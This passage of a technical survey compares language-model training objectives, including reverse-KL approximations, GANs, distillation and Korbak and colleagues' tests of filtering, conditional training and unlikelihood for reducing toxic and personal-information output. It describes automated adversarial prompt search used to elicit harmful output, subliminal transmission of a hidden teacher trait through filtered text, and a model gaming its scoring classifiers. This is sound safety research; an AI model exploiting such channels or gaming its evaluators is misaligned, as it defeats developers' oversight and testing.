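A developer can still approximate the missing probabilities, train a second network to estimate $p/q$, choose a loss outside this family, or replace the data with a target whose probabilities are known.

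### Approximating reverse KL by reweighting tokens

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MIXCE*, took the first approach. Their objective mixes the ordinary log loss with its mirror image, the reverse cross-entropy:

$$-\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[\log q(x)] - (1-\eta)\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[\log p(x)]$$

At $\eta = 1$ this is maximum likelihood. The second term is reverse KL without the model's entropy, so on its own it favours a model that always writes the single most probable text. Zhang, Wu and colleagues expected the log loss to counteract this.

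They approximate the gradient of the second expectation in three steps:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p(x)] \;\approx\; \nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{q}[p(x)] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{p}\big[q(x)\,\nabla\log q(x)\big] \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}_{p}\Big[\sum_t q_t\,\nabla\log q_t\Big]$$

The first step replaces the log probability with the probability. The middle step is exact, and turns an average over the model's samples into an average over training text, which removes the need to know $p(x)$. The last step replaces the probability of the whole text, which is vanishingly small for long texts, with the probability $q_t$ of each token. The result is maximum likelihood with a weight on each token's gradient:

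$$w = \eta + (1-\eta)\,q_t$$

This costs no more to compute than the log loss. But the approximation loses an important property of reverse KL, because the data distribution is no longer the optimum. Suppose only two tokens can follow a context and one of them leads to hate. Solving for the minimum gives the following probabilities of hate for a model with unlimited capacity:

| Hateful share in the data | $\eta = 1$ | $\eta = 0.5$ | $\eta = 0.1$ |
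|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| 80% | 80% | 87% | 97% |

This objective would make the model produce common continuations even more often than they appear in the data. Even with unlimited capacity, the model would therefore produce hateful text less often after neutral openings and more often after hateful ones.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues compared the approximation with what it approximates by building artificial languages in which they knew every probability. Each word depended only on the one before it, and some pairs of words never occurred. The table shows the results for a vocabulary of 1,000 words, with word-pair frequencies taken from web text. The overall error is the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the true distribution, which is a bounded, symmetric measure.

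| Objective | Overall error | Average probability of an impossible pair |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL (maximum likelihood) | 0.081 | 0.000150 |
| Reverse KL | 0.330 | 0.000006 |
| Mixture of the two | 0.075 | 0.000117 |
| MixCE with the true probabilities | 0.074 | 0.000114 |
| MixCE as approximated | 0.079 | 0.000142 |

Reverse KL nearly eliminated the impossible pairs, but its overall error was four times that of maximum likelihood. The ratio was about the same with a vocabulary of only 20 words, where maximum likelihood matched the language almost perfectly. This suggests that much of the extra error came from difficulty in optimising reverse KL, and not just from a shortage of capacity. The mixtures did slightly better than either divergence alone, though the approximation kept only about a quarter of the gain in overall error.

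Zhang, Wu and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia, web text and stories. These results are for the largest version they used, which has 774 million parameters, with text sampled from its full distribution. Each pair of numbers gives the result for maximum likelihood first and MixCE second.

| Text | Perplexity | Mauve | Human judgements in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 18.2 / 23.4 | 0.75 / 0.95 | 85 / 135 |
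| Web text | 14.1 / 14.7 | 0.81 / 0.94 | 79 / 139 |
| Stories | 22.0 / 21.0 | 0.87 / 0.94 | 119 / 111 |

People preferred the MixCE samples for two of the three kinds of text. But when both models sampled from a truncated distribution, with the cut-off tuned for each, their automatic scores were about equal. Truncated sampling takes much less compute than retraining, and a developer can undo it. Text length also affected the Mauve scores, and when Zhang, Wu and colleagues compared fragments of equal length, both models scored above 0.9. Training with $\eta = 0$ produced degenerate text. The best $\eta$ varied between datasets. The researchers regard this as an obstacle to using the method for pretraining, because trying many values would be too expensive. They did not know whether the method makes output less biased.

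An earlier method, GOLD, uses reinforcement learning to derive nearly the same weighting. Pang and He (2020), in *Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations*, argue that maximum likelihood rewards recall, since the model must give probability to everything people write, while readers judge precision, since they see only what the model writes. GOLD treats the training texts as demonstrations and multiplies each token's gradient by $q_t$ and by an estimate of future reward. If that reward is constant, the gradient is the same as MixCE's at $\eta = 0$. The versions that worked best computed the reward from the probabilities that a maximum likelihood model gave to the current token and the next few.

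GOLD raised the BLEU score of a German–English translation model from 34.6 to 35.5, while its perplexity on human translations rose from 5.3 to 6.9. For one older network that writes questions about a passage, BLEU rose from 14.2 to 16.1 and perplexity from 29 to 158. A translation system needs only one good answer, but a base model needs broad coverage for later training. GOLD's reward also measures how typical the text is, so in a forum full of abuse, another abusive post would receive a high reward.

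### Adversarial training

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, avoids the need for $p(x)$ by training a second network, the discriminator, to tell real text from generated text. The discriminator outputs a probability $D(x)$ that a text is real, and the two networks compete over

$$\min_q\,\max_D\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[\log(1-D(x))]$$

For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator outputs $p/(p+q)$. From this one can recover the ratio $p/q$ as $D/(1-D)$, which is just what the corpus alone did not supply. With that ideal discriminator, the generator minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence

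$$JS(p,q) = \tfrac12 KL(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac12 KL(q\,\|\,m), \qquad m = \tfrac12(p+q)$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is zero only when $q = p$ and never exceeds 0.69 nats. If the generator omits 3% of the data but otherwise matches it, the divergence is about 0.01 nats, whatever the 3% contains. The discriminator is trained to tell real text from generated text and does not detect harm. Hateful posts in the corpus are real text, so a generator that never wrote any would give the discriminator a way to tell the two apart.

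Adversarial training is also harder for text than for images. An image generator can adjust each pixel slightly in the direction that makes the discriminator more likely to accept the image, but a language model picks whole words, which cannot be adjusted slightly. Most text GANs therefore use reinforcement learning. The generator writes a passage, receives the discriminator's score as its reward, and makes highly scored choices more likely. One score for a whole passage gives little information about which words were wrong, so some systems score an unfinished sentence by completing it several times and averaging the scores of the completions.

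Early papers reported that GANs wrote better sentences than maximum likelihood models. Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018), in *Language GANs Falling Short*, showed that most of these comparisons had ignored diversity. They changed the sampling temperature of a maximum likelihood model, a number that divides its scores before the softmax. Lowering it makes likely words even likelier. On a standard test, a known network generates the training data and then scores each model's samples, with lower scores better:

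| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| SeqGAN | 8.74 |
| RankGAN | 8.25 |
| LeakGAN | 7.04 |
| Maximum likelihood, temperature 1 | 9.40 |
| Maximum likelihood, temperature 0.4 | 5.50 |
| Maximum likelihood, temperature 0.001 | 4.58 |

The maximum likelihood model came last at its normal temperature, but it beat every GAN at a lower one. The best score went to a model that wrote nearly the same sequence every time, so a high score on this test did not require diverse output. Caccia and colleagues then compared models over a range of temperatures. At any given level of diversity, maximum likelihood produced better text than the GANs, even though they had tried 300 configurations of their own GAN and only 50 for maximum likelihood. They also found that most of the official GAN implementations were prone to extreme mode collapse.

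*Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) considerably narrowed the gap between GANs and maximum likelihood. Its ScratchGAN scored slightly better than maximum likelihood on a measure of overall resemblance to real text, but its local consistency was worse, and another measure suggested that the maximum likelihood samples were more diverse. The models were small, so the results are weak evidence of how a discriminator would perform at today's scale. But they show that better samples from a GAN can be a sign that it has stopped producing the harder ones.

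### Recent objectives that compare samples with data

Two methods from 2026 revive the idea of training on the model's own samples, and both deal with collapse explicitly. Energy-Based Fine-Tuning, from Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, uses a loss that is not an $f$-divergence, so the need for $p(x)$ does not arise. A frozen copy of the model converts each text into a vector $\phi$ of its internal activations. For every context, the loss is the squared distance between the average vector of the model's continuations and that of real ones:

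$$\Big\|\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat y\sim q}[\phi(\hat y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[\phi(y)]\,\Big\|^2$$

The model writes several short continuations $\hat y_1,\dots,\hat y_n$ of a real prefix, and each one receives the reward

$$r_j = 2\,\phi(\hat y_j)\cdot\phi(y) - \frac{2}{n-1}\sum_{i\neq j}\phi(\hat y_j)\cdot\phi(\hat y_i)$$

where $y$ is the real continuation. The first term rewards resemblance to the real text. The second penalises resemblance to the model's other continuations, which discourages collapse.

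Jelassi and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on 100,000 programming questions and answers. For comparison, they trained others with maximum likelihood and with reinforcement learning that rewarded code for passing tests. The table gives the best result for each method.

| Training | Correct, most likely answer | Pass@16 | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.4% | 71.5% | 0.34 |
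| Maximum likelihood | 48.3% | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| Energy-Based Fine-Tuning | 54.8% | 77.1% | 0.21 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.5% | 75.2% | 0.77 |

The new method achieved a lower log loss than training on log loss directly, even when Jelassi and colleagues removed log loss from their objective. Pass@16 also rose, so the model did not lose coverage as it gained accuracy on this task. Although the model trained on continuations of only eight tokens, much longer continuations also matched real text more closely.

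None of this makes the objective safer by itself. If the features are rich enough to distinguish any two distributions, the loss is zero only when the model matches the data distribution, including its hateful continuations. Jelassi and colleagues did not measure harmful output. They tested the method on models with up to 7 billion parameters, and they recommend it for fine-tuning after ordinary training because sampling makes each update slower.

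The other method does apply to pretraining. In Gladstone, Ji and Du (2026), in *Explorative Modeling*, the model looks for the best match between its output and the data before each update. In the forward version, it generates $K$ candidates and trains only the one closest to a given data point. Every data point pulls on some candidate, and Gladstone and colleagues show that this amounts to maximum likelihood for a mixture of the candidates. In the reverse version, the model generates one sample and trains it towards the closest of $K$ data points. With many data points, and after a slight blurring of the data distribution $p$, this minimises approximately

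$$KL(q\,\|\,p) + H(q)$$

where $H(q)$ is the entropy of the model's output. The model can lower this loss simply by becoming less varied. The sum equals the reverse cross-entropy from MixCE, so it has the same degenerate optimum, a model that always produces the most typical sample. Gladstone and colleagues suggest adding an entropy bonus that cancels $H(q)$ and leaves pure reverse KL, or combining the two versions.

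The main experiments used the forward version. It matched the final quality of a strong image generator with 6.2 times fewer training samples. With eight candidates, it also improved the trade-off between quality and variety in a language model that fills in masked words. These results are not evidence for pretraining with reverse KL, because the forward version is an objective that covers the data.

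### Distillation from a teacher with known probabilities

Reverse KL becomes practical when the target is another model, because that model's probabilities can be computed for any text. In distillation, a student model learns to match a teacher model's probabilities. Developers already pretrain some smaller models this way.

Zucchet and Linderman studied how the choice of divergence affects the student's entropy. For forward KL they prove an exact result. When training has converged, the student's average entropy equals the teacher's plus the remaining divergence between them:

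$$H(\text{student}) = H(\text{teacher}) + KL(\text{teacher}\,\|\,\text{student})$$

A student that can't match its teacher ends up more random than the teacher. In the special case of ordinary pretraining, the data is the teacher, and the result implies that a model's entropy should equal its training loss. Zucchet and Linderman confirmed this on the OLMo 2 and Pythia models. Pretrained models thus tend to err more by giving probability to text outside the data than by being overconfident about common text.

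Reverse KL usually lowers the student's entropy, but in Zucchet and Linderman's small artificial model it raised entropy once the task became too hard for the student. They also distilled larger Qwen3 models into one with 0.6 billion parameters on mathematics problems, varying the divergence and, independently, whether the student or the teacher generated the training text. The divergence affected entropy two to three times as much as the source of the text. In another experiment, the teacher was the student itself with extra information about the answer. Entropy collapsed under reverse KL because every loss of variety in the student carried over to its next teacher.

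If the teacher is well behaved, the direction of the KL divergence could matter for safety. Suppose the teacher produces harmful text once in a million outputs, the student does so 1% of the time, and they otherwise agree. The forward KL is then 0.010 nats and the reverse KL is 0.082. If the teacher's rate is one in a billion instead, the forward KL is still 0.010, but the reverse KL rises to 0.151. Reverse KL penalises the student more heavily the less likely its output is under the teacher, while forward KL barely changes. A student too small to copy its teacher exactly might therefore produce less harmful text under reverse KL. Zucchet and Linderman measured entropy and task performance, so this remains a prediction.

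Neither direction of KL protects against a teacher with a hidden flaw. In subliminal learning, a student picks up a trait from its teacher through unrelated text. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this in base models in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They fine-tuned a teacher on invented documents that presented bears, for example, as the animal people love most. The student then wrote continuations of ordinary text, and they discarded any that mentioned the animal or words associated with it. They trained the student to match the teacher's next-token probabilities on the remaining continuations. They trained a control student the same way, using a teacher whose documents mentioned no animals.

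Students acquired the teacher's preference under reverse KL over the whole vocabulary. They also acquired it in separate experiments with forward KL restricted to the teacher's most likely tokens, where the effect was strongest with 5 to 30 tokens at each position. The two sets of experiments differ in more than the direction of the KL divergence, so they do not show which direction transmits the preference more strongly. But transmission in both cases fits the mathematics, since both divergences reach zero only when the student has copied the teacher completely, including its preference.

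The teacher's probabilities for animal names carried much of the signal, even in text that mentioned no animals. When Tang and colleagues removed 43 animal-name tokens from the restricted loss, the effect shrank sharply, though it did not disappear when teacher and student started from the same base model. The two models did not need to be related, since with reverse KL the bear preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, including pairs with different architectures. Most of the detailed experiments used models with 160 million parameters, and a preference for bears is harmless, so how readily a dangerous trait would pass between large models is uncertain.

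For a developer who distils a base model, these results make the choice of teacher more important than the direction of the divergence. Testing the teacher's behaviour may not be enough to choose well. When Tang and colleagues moved the statements about bears from the end of each document to the beginning, the teacher expressed the preference about as strongly as before but passed on much less of it. A developer would therefore also need to examine the teacher's training data.

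## Five alternatives to maximum likelihood compared on the same data

Korbak and colleagues compared maximum likelihood with five objectives that, unlike reverse KL and adversarial training, use harm labels. They trained a small language model with each of the six objectives on the same data, then measured how much undesirable text each model produced and how much capability it had lost. Much of the later work on pretraining objectives starts from this comparison.

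### Three tasks and their scorers

All the models used the architecture of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and had a training budget of 3.32 billion tokens. Korbak and colleagues repeated the comparison on three tasks. In each, a program gave every sentence or line of code a score $R$, with higher scores for better text.

- Toxicity: the training text came from the Pile, a public collection of web pages, books and papers. Detoxify, a classifier trained on online comments, estimated the probability that a sentence was toxic, and $R$ was minus that probability.
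- Personal information: the text again came from the Pile. A program called Scrubadub counted email addresses, phone numbers and similar details, and $R$ was minus the count per character. It also counted names of people, places and organisations, so a sentence about Napoleon in Moscow scored badly.
- Code style: the data was Python code from GitHub, and $R$ was minus the number of violations per character of PEP8, Python's style guide. Untidy code is hardly dangerous, but a program can detect it with few mistakes.

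Korbak and colleagues measured propensity with a misalignment score, the average of $-R$ over each model's unprompted samples. They measured general capability by estimating the forward KL divergence from GPT-3 to each model, using text that GPT-3 had generated. For code, they replaced GPT-3 with a version of Codex, OpenAI's programming model. They acknowledged that the KL measure favours models trained like GPT-3, with maximum likelihood.

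Labelling the corpus for toxicity added about a third to the compute needed for one training run. Detoxify had about as many parameters as the language models, and running a network over text takes roughly a third of the compute of training on it. The labels can be reused, and the same classifier would add a far smaller fraction to the compute needed to train a larger model.

### How each objective uses the score

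A document $x$ consists of segments $x^1, x^2, \dots$, which are sentences or lines of code. Maximum likelihood maximises $\sum_i \log q(x^i \mid x^{<i})$. Each of the five alternatives modifies this sum.

Filtering drops every document whose average score is too low:

$$\begin{cases}\sum_i \log q(x^i\mid x^{<i}) & \text{if the average of } R(x^i) \text{ exceeds } t\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

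Korbak and colleagues made several passes over the remaining documents, so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

Conditional training keeps all the documents and inserts a control token $c^i$ before each segment. The token marks the segment as good if its score reaches a threshold, and as bad otherwise. The model then learns the text and the tokens together by ordinary maximum likelihood:

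$$\sum_i \log q(c^i, x^i \mid c^{<i}, x^{<i})$$

Korbak and colleagues generated text by starting with the "good" token. Korbak (2024) describes this as Bayesian conditioning in *Aligning language models with human preferences*. The ideal model samples from $p(x\mid\text{good})$, which is proportional to $p(x)\,p(\text{good}\mid x)$, and still covers bad text under the other label. The toxicity threshold was strict, at a probability of 0.056%. Korbak and colleagues told a forum reader that they tended to mark only about the safest 5% of sentences as good.

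Unlikelihood training uses maximum likelihood on good segments. On bad segments, it rewards the model for giving a low probability to each token $x^i_j$:

$$\sum_{i:\,R(x^i)>t}\log q(x^i\mid x^{<i}) \;+\; \alpha\sum_{i:\,R(x^i)\le t}\;\sum_j \log\big(1-q(x^i_j\mid \cdot)\big)$$

The dot stands for all the text before the token, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Reward-weighted regression gives each segment a weight that rises with its score:

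$$\sum_i e^{R(x^i)/\beta}\,\log q(x^i\mid x^{<i})$$

A small $\beta$ makes the weights differ sharply, but Korbak and colleagues chose large values. For toxicity they used $\beta = 1$, so a sentence that was certainly toxic kept a weight of $e^{-1}$, or 0.37, compared with 1 for a clean one. With these weights, an ideal model would reduce a 3% share of toxic sentences only to about 1.1%. For personal information they used $\beta = 10$. One email address in a sentence of 50 characters then gives a weight of 0.998, almost the same as the weight of 1 that maximum likelihood gives every sentence.

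Advantage-weighted regression compares the score with what the model expected. A second output of the network, $V$, estimates the segment's score at each token, and the weight depends on the difference:

$$\alpha\sum_i\sum_j e^{(R(x^i)-V^i_j)/\beta}\,\log q(x^i_j\mid\cdot)\;-\;(1-\alpha)\sum_i\sum_j\big(V^i_j-R(x^i)\big)^2$$

The second sum trains $V$ to predict the score accurately. If a sentence turns abusive and $V$ did not predict the low score, the weights are low. But once $V$ predicts it, the difference shrinks towards zero and the weight returns to about 1, so the model learns to continue the abuse at nearly full strength. TaiLr has a similar weakness, even though it uses no harm labels.

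### What unlikelihood does to a single token

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues developed the method in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) to stop models repeating themselves. When their maximum likelihood model always chose the most likely next token, an average of 43% of its short word sequences were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. They added a penalty for tokens that had already appeared but kept the log loss for the token that actually came next, so the model always learned what to write instead. In the version that Korbak and colleagues used, the model is trained on a bad sentence with only the penalty.

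For a token with probability $q$, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla\log(1-q) = -\frac{q}{1-q}\,\nabla\log q$$

An unlikelihood step is thus a maximum likelihood step with the sign reversed, multiplied by the token's odds. The table shows the size of each method's gradient with respect to the logits.

| Probability of the token | Odds | Maximum likelihood, push on its score | Unlikelihood, push on its score | Unlikelihood, total push on all other scores |
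|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | +0.99 | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| 50% | 1 | +0.50 | −0.50 | +0.50 |
| 99% | 99 | +0.01 | −0.99 | +0.99 |

*Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) warns that the odds grow without limit as the model becomes more confident, and that the resulting gradients can overwrite what the model has learned. The paper uses an $\alpha$ of 0.0001, the smallest of three values tested. But the odds multiply a gradient that shrinks as confidence grows, so the resulting gradient on any score never exceeds 1. The damage is easier to explain by where the probability goes.

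Suppose that after "My neighbour is an", a model gives 50% to "idiot", 30% to "imbecile", 15% to "artist" and 5% to everything else. When unlikelihood penalises "idiot", it raises the other words' scores in proportion to their probabilities. A step of size 1 lowers "idiot" to 33% and raises "imbecile" to 43% and "artist" to 19%. "Imbecile" gains the most because it was already the most likely alternative. Training would eventually penalise it too, if it appears in enough bad sentences. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a stronger form of this, the squeezing effect, in training that simply reverses the log loss. That effect is worst when the penalised token is already improbable. Unlikelihood largely avoids that case because it changes the scores less as the token's probability falls.

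Ordinary words suffer as well. The label covers a whole sentence, so the penalty falls on "my", "is" and "an" as much as on "idiot". It is also strongest on the most predictable words. Consider a word that always follows a certain phrase, and let $g$ be the share of its occurrences that are in good sentences. If the model can't tell from the context whether the sentence is good, the best probability for that word is

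$$q = \frac{g}{g+\alpha(1-g)}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, this equals $g$. If half the occurrences are in bad sentences, the model learns to give the word a probability of 50%, although it always comes next. With $\alpha = 0.01$, that probability is 99%. Korbak and colleagues used $\alpha = 1$ for toxicity and personal information and 0.01 for code.

For toxicity, unlikelihood penalised every sentence with a toxicity probability above 0.078%. Conditional training used a threshold not much lower than this, and only about 5% of sentences fell below it, so unlikelihood probably penalised a lot of harmless text.

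Penalising tokens can raise perplexity even when the model also learns the correct token. Lin, Han and Joty (2021) tested the method of Welleck and colleagues on Wikipedia articles in *Straight to the Gradient*. With $\alpha = 1$, repetition fell but perplexity rose from 13.2 to 16.1. They suggest that the penalty can push down the correct token when a penalised token has more than half the probability. This appears to be a mistake, because it assumes that training reduces the size of the gradient. Training follows the gradient, and the derivation by Welleck and colleagues shows that this always raises the correct token's score.

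### Less undesirable text, at different costs

Conditional training lowered the average toxicity score from 0.0141 under maximum likelihood to 0.0011, a factor of 13. The scores are classifier probabilities averaged over samples, so at most 0.22% of the conditional model's samples can have scored above 0.5, compared with at most 2.8% for maximum likelihood. Scores for conditional training and filtering were still falling when training ended, which suggests that more data would have lowered them further.

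Filtering also did well and produced the tidiest code, but it moved the model considerably further from GPT-3 on the personal information and code style tasks. Unlikelihood greatly reduced toxicity but only slightly reduced personal information and style violations. The two regression methods did poorly on all three tasks, which is unsurprising because their weights barely distinguish good text from bad.

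Korbak and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on eight classification tasks from GLUE, a standard test of language understanding. They did this for the toxicity and personal information models, with these average scores:

| Pretraining objective | Toxicity models | Personal information models |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional training | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
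| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted regression | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 58.2 | 70.1 |

A network with no pretraining scored 53.4, so reward-weighted regression lost about three-quarters of the benefit of pretraining on the toxicity task. The objective may not be the cause, because Korbak and colleagues tuned the batch size separately for each objective. For toxicity, they trained both regression models with batches of 1,024 and the others with batches of 64, so the regression models received a sixteenth as many updates for the same number of tokens. On personal information, where every model used batches of 64, advantage-weighted regression scored slightly above maximum likelihood. Most differences in that column are small compared with the variation between fine-tuning runs, and the study's error bars do not include variation between pretraining runs.

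Results were similar on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Conditional training was slightly more accurate than maximum likelihood on both the toxicity and personal information tasks. Unlikelihood matched maximum likelihood on the personal information task but had very low accuracy on the toxicity task. One plausible reason, based on the calculation for predictable words, is that penalizing most sentences would damage ordinary vocabulary and grammar.

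The results for code were less favourable to conditional training. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, maximum likelihood had a clearer lead over all the other objectives. Only filtering matched it, and only when each model had 100 attempts. Both regression methods matched or beat conditional training, and unlikelihood came last. Filtering did best of the five alternatives, although its KL divergence from Codex had suggested a large loss of capability. KL divergence from a strong model is therefore a doubtful measure of how much capability a user would lose.

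None of the five objectives caused a collapse in diversity. Conditional training and, to a lesser extent, filtering made the samples somewhat less varied overall. Unlikelihood and the regression methods kept the variety, but words repeated slightly more within each sample.

The programs that labeled the training data also produced all the misalignment scores, which Korbak and colleagues used to choose the settings for each objective. A model could therefore improve its score by learning to write misaligned text that the programs fail to detect, or by avoiding harmless text that they penalize. A low score for personal information might mean that the model does not reveal phone numbers, or only that it seldom mentions people and places. A separate classifier or human raters could distinguish these cases, but the study used neither for its main scores.

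### Ten rounds of adversarial prompts

To test elicitability, Korbak and colleagues had InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, search for prompts that drew bad output from each model. The search began with a pool of prompts known or expected to draw such output. In each round, they scored every new prompt by the average score of 512 responses to it, then showed InstructGPT four of the more successful prompts and asked for more like them. They ran ten rounds and repeated the whole search ten times for each model and task.

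Conditional training and filtering were generally the most robust. On toxicity and personal information, the conditional model's average score after ten rounds was much lower than the maximum likelihood model's after one. So lower propensity came with lower average elicitability, which the Bayesian calculation for the 3% corpus gave no reason to expect. This may be because the "good" token stays in the context with the hostile prompt and provides evidence against a harmful continuation. But filtering uses no such token, so this can't be the whole explanation.

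The scores of all five kinds of model kept rising from round to round, with no clear plateau after ten. The results for the most successful prompts are also less reassuring than the averages. For each model, the table gives the average score of the responses to the most successful prompt that Korbak and colleagues list.

| Task | Maximum likelihood | Conditional training | Unlikelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
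| Toxicity | 0.96 | 0.16 | 0.008 |
| Personal information | 0.036 | 0.058 | not listed |
| Code style | 0.41 | 0.71 | not listed |

On two of the three tasks, the worst prompt produced worse output from the conditional model than from the maximum likelihood model. On the personal information task, that prompt was a list of made-up email addresses, which the model presumably continued. The code result is weaker evidence, because the score included the prompt itself, which was badly formatted. An attacker needs only one prompt that works, so the average score over a pool of prompts can overstate how well a model is protected.

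Unlikelihood was by far the most robust method on toxicity and the least robust on personal information. Its worst listed prompt for toxicity was the letter "B", with a score of 0.008. It also did well on a fixed set of difficult prompts from Gehman and colleagues. But the same model could seldom predict the last word of a passage, so some of its apparent safety may come from being a poor language model.

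### Labels from the start or only at the end

The study's most influential claim is that using feedback throughout pretraining works better than adding it afterwards. To test this, Korbak and colleagues took the maximum likelihood models at 50% and 90% of the way through training, trained them on the remaining data with each of the five objectives, and compared the results with conditional training from the start.

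Conditional training from the start gave lower scores on every task, with a clear gap on toxicity and personal information. For personal information, the misalignment scores were:

| Training | Tokens with feedback | Misalignment score |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional training throughout | 3.32 billion | 0.0013 |
| Maximum likelihood, then feedback for the last half | about 1.66 billion | 0.0018 |
| Maximum likelihood, then feedback for the last tenth | about 0.33 billion | 0.0023 |

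The paper's text reports the score of 0.0023 for fine-tuning on "3.3B tokens", and Korbak repeats this in the 2024 thesis. That token count can't be right, because it equals the entire training budget. The description of the experiment gives 300 million tokens, and the forum post and figure captions give 330 million, which is a tenth of the budget. The paper also describes pretraining with feedback as "two to three times more effective" than the short fine-tuning run, but on these figures its score was 1.8 times lower.

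The gap was larger under adversarial prompting. On personal information, the model trained with labels from the start took ten rounds to reach the score that a fine-tuned model had after one round.

This experiment confounds the timing of feedback with its amount. The model trained conditionally throughout saw ten times as many labelled tokens as the one that received feedback only for the last tenth, and Korbak and colleagues conclude that alignment is closely tied to the quantity of feedback. The short run with conditional training was also at a disadvantage because adding two new control tokens to an existing model visibly worsened its alignment and capabilities for about the first 100 million tokens, almost a third of the run. A fairer test of the Fresh Start Hypothesis would give two models the same number of labelled tokens, one early and one late, with the control tokens in both vocabularies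 from the beginning.

The comparison also leaves out most of what developers now do after pretraining. Korbak and colleagues tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but excluded it because it was not competitive with their other methods. No model in the study learned to follow instructions or refuse requests. The researchers also did not post-train a conditionally pretrained model, so the study does not show whether its advantage would last.

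### Evidence from larger models

No one appears to have published a repeat of the full comparison with larger models. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of unlikelihood in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*. Starting near the end of pretraining for OLMo 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, they continued training it on another 4 billion tokens. About 5% of these tokens came from Reddit documents that had failed the original toxicity filter.

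Wang and colleagues compared ordinary maximum likelihood on all the text with two methods that treat toxic sentences differently. One applied unlikelihood to them. The other, masking, set the loss on toxic tokens to zero but left them in the context, so the model still used them to predict later text. Models trained with either method produced less toxic output than those trained with maximum likelihood, and their internal representations better separated toxic comments from harmless ones. The advantage remained after Wang and colleagues trained the models on 150,000 instruction-following examples.

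Unlikelihood did much less damage here than in the toxicity experiment of Korbak and colleagues. Wang and colleagues penalised only sentences that their classifier rated above 0.99, a total of 34 million tokens, or less than 1% of the training text. When they also penalised doubtful sentences, performance fell slightly. Even with the narrow penalty, perplexity on harmless Reddit text was 17.9, compared with 17.4 for maximum likelihood and 17.1 for masking. Perplexity on the general corpus was the same for all three. The damage was confined to harmless text that resembled what the penalty targeted, as one would expect if the penalty spreads to similar contexts.

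A second experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that the penalty may often be unnecessary if the model has not yet learned the unwanted output. They fine-tuned the same model on facts about invented authors, trying to teach it the facts but not the authors' names. With maximum likelihood, 34% of answers contained an author's name. Masking the names, which only removes the reward for producing them, reduced this to 4.1%, and unlikelihood, which penalizes them, reduced it to 1.5%. Masking gave fully correct answers 21% of the time and unlikelihood 22%, compared with 28% for maximum likelihood.

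Evidence on whether such gains survive post-training is mixed. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of how text about AI affects models trained on it, found that the gap between models trained on filtered and unfiltered data largely disappeared after post-training. Its models had also received extra examples of well-behaved AI, so filtering may have had little further effect. Wang and colleagues used fairly light instruction training, which may explain why the differences they found lasted.

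Results from larger models confirm that labels need not reduce capability in conditional training. In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate documents for qualities such as expertise and accuracy, and placed the rating before the text. A 7.5-billion-parameter model pretrained from scratch with these labels on part of its data averaged 48.7% on a set of benchmarks, compared with 43.1% without them. Most of the gain was in mathematics and code, where the much smaller conditional model of Korbak and colleagues had lost capability. But the ratings described quality, not harm, and Cui and colleagues report no measurements of harmful output, so their results don't show whether the thirteenfold drop in toxicity would hold at that size.

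## Labelling harmful text instead of removing it

Conditional training, one of the two most robust methods in the comparison by Korbak and colleagues, keeps maximum likelihood and only adds a classifier's labels to the text. Its safety therefore depends on how accurate those labels are and on who chooses the label when the model generates text.

### The same objective on labelled text

Write $c$ for the label and $x$ for the text. The loss is

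$$-\mathbb{E}_{(c,x)\sim p}\big[\log q(c,x)\big] = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log q(c)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\log q(x\mid c)\big]$$

The ideal model matches the joint distribution of labels and text. If it sampled its own labels, it would generate harmful text exactly as often as the corpus contains it. Fixing the label to "good" makes it sample from $p(x\mid\text{good})$ instead.

Labelling need not raise the loss either. The classifier computes the label from the text, so adding the label doesn't increase the entropy. The penalty for giving rare text too little probability applies under both labels, so the model has to predict harmful documents about as well as an ordinary model does.

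How safe the "good" label is depends on the classifier. Suppose 2% of the corpus is harmful, the classifier catches 90% of that, and it wrongly flags 1% of harmless text. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{harmful}\mid\text{good})=\frac{0.02\times0.10}{0.02\times0.10+0.98\times0.99}\approx0.21\%$$

This is about a tenfold reduction, which is the most a classifier can achieve if it misses a tenth of harmful text. One that misses a hundredth could achieve at most a hundredfold reduction. False alarms hardly affect the harmful share under the "good" label, which would rise only to 0.25% if the classifier flagged 20% of harmless text. But if most of that wrongly flagged text were about medicine, for example, the model would seldom write about medicine under the "good" label.

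An ideal model trained only on the text the classifier passed would produce exactly the same output as the conditional model under its "good" label. But the conditional model also learns from the text labelled "bad". In the example, 65% of that text is harmful, so choosing the "bad" label produces harmful text 32 times as often as it appears in the corpus.

### What a harmful prompt does to the label

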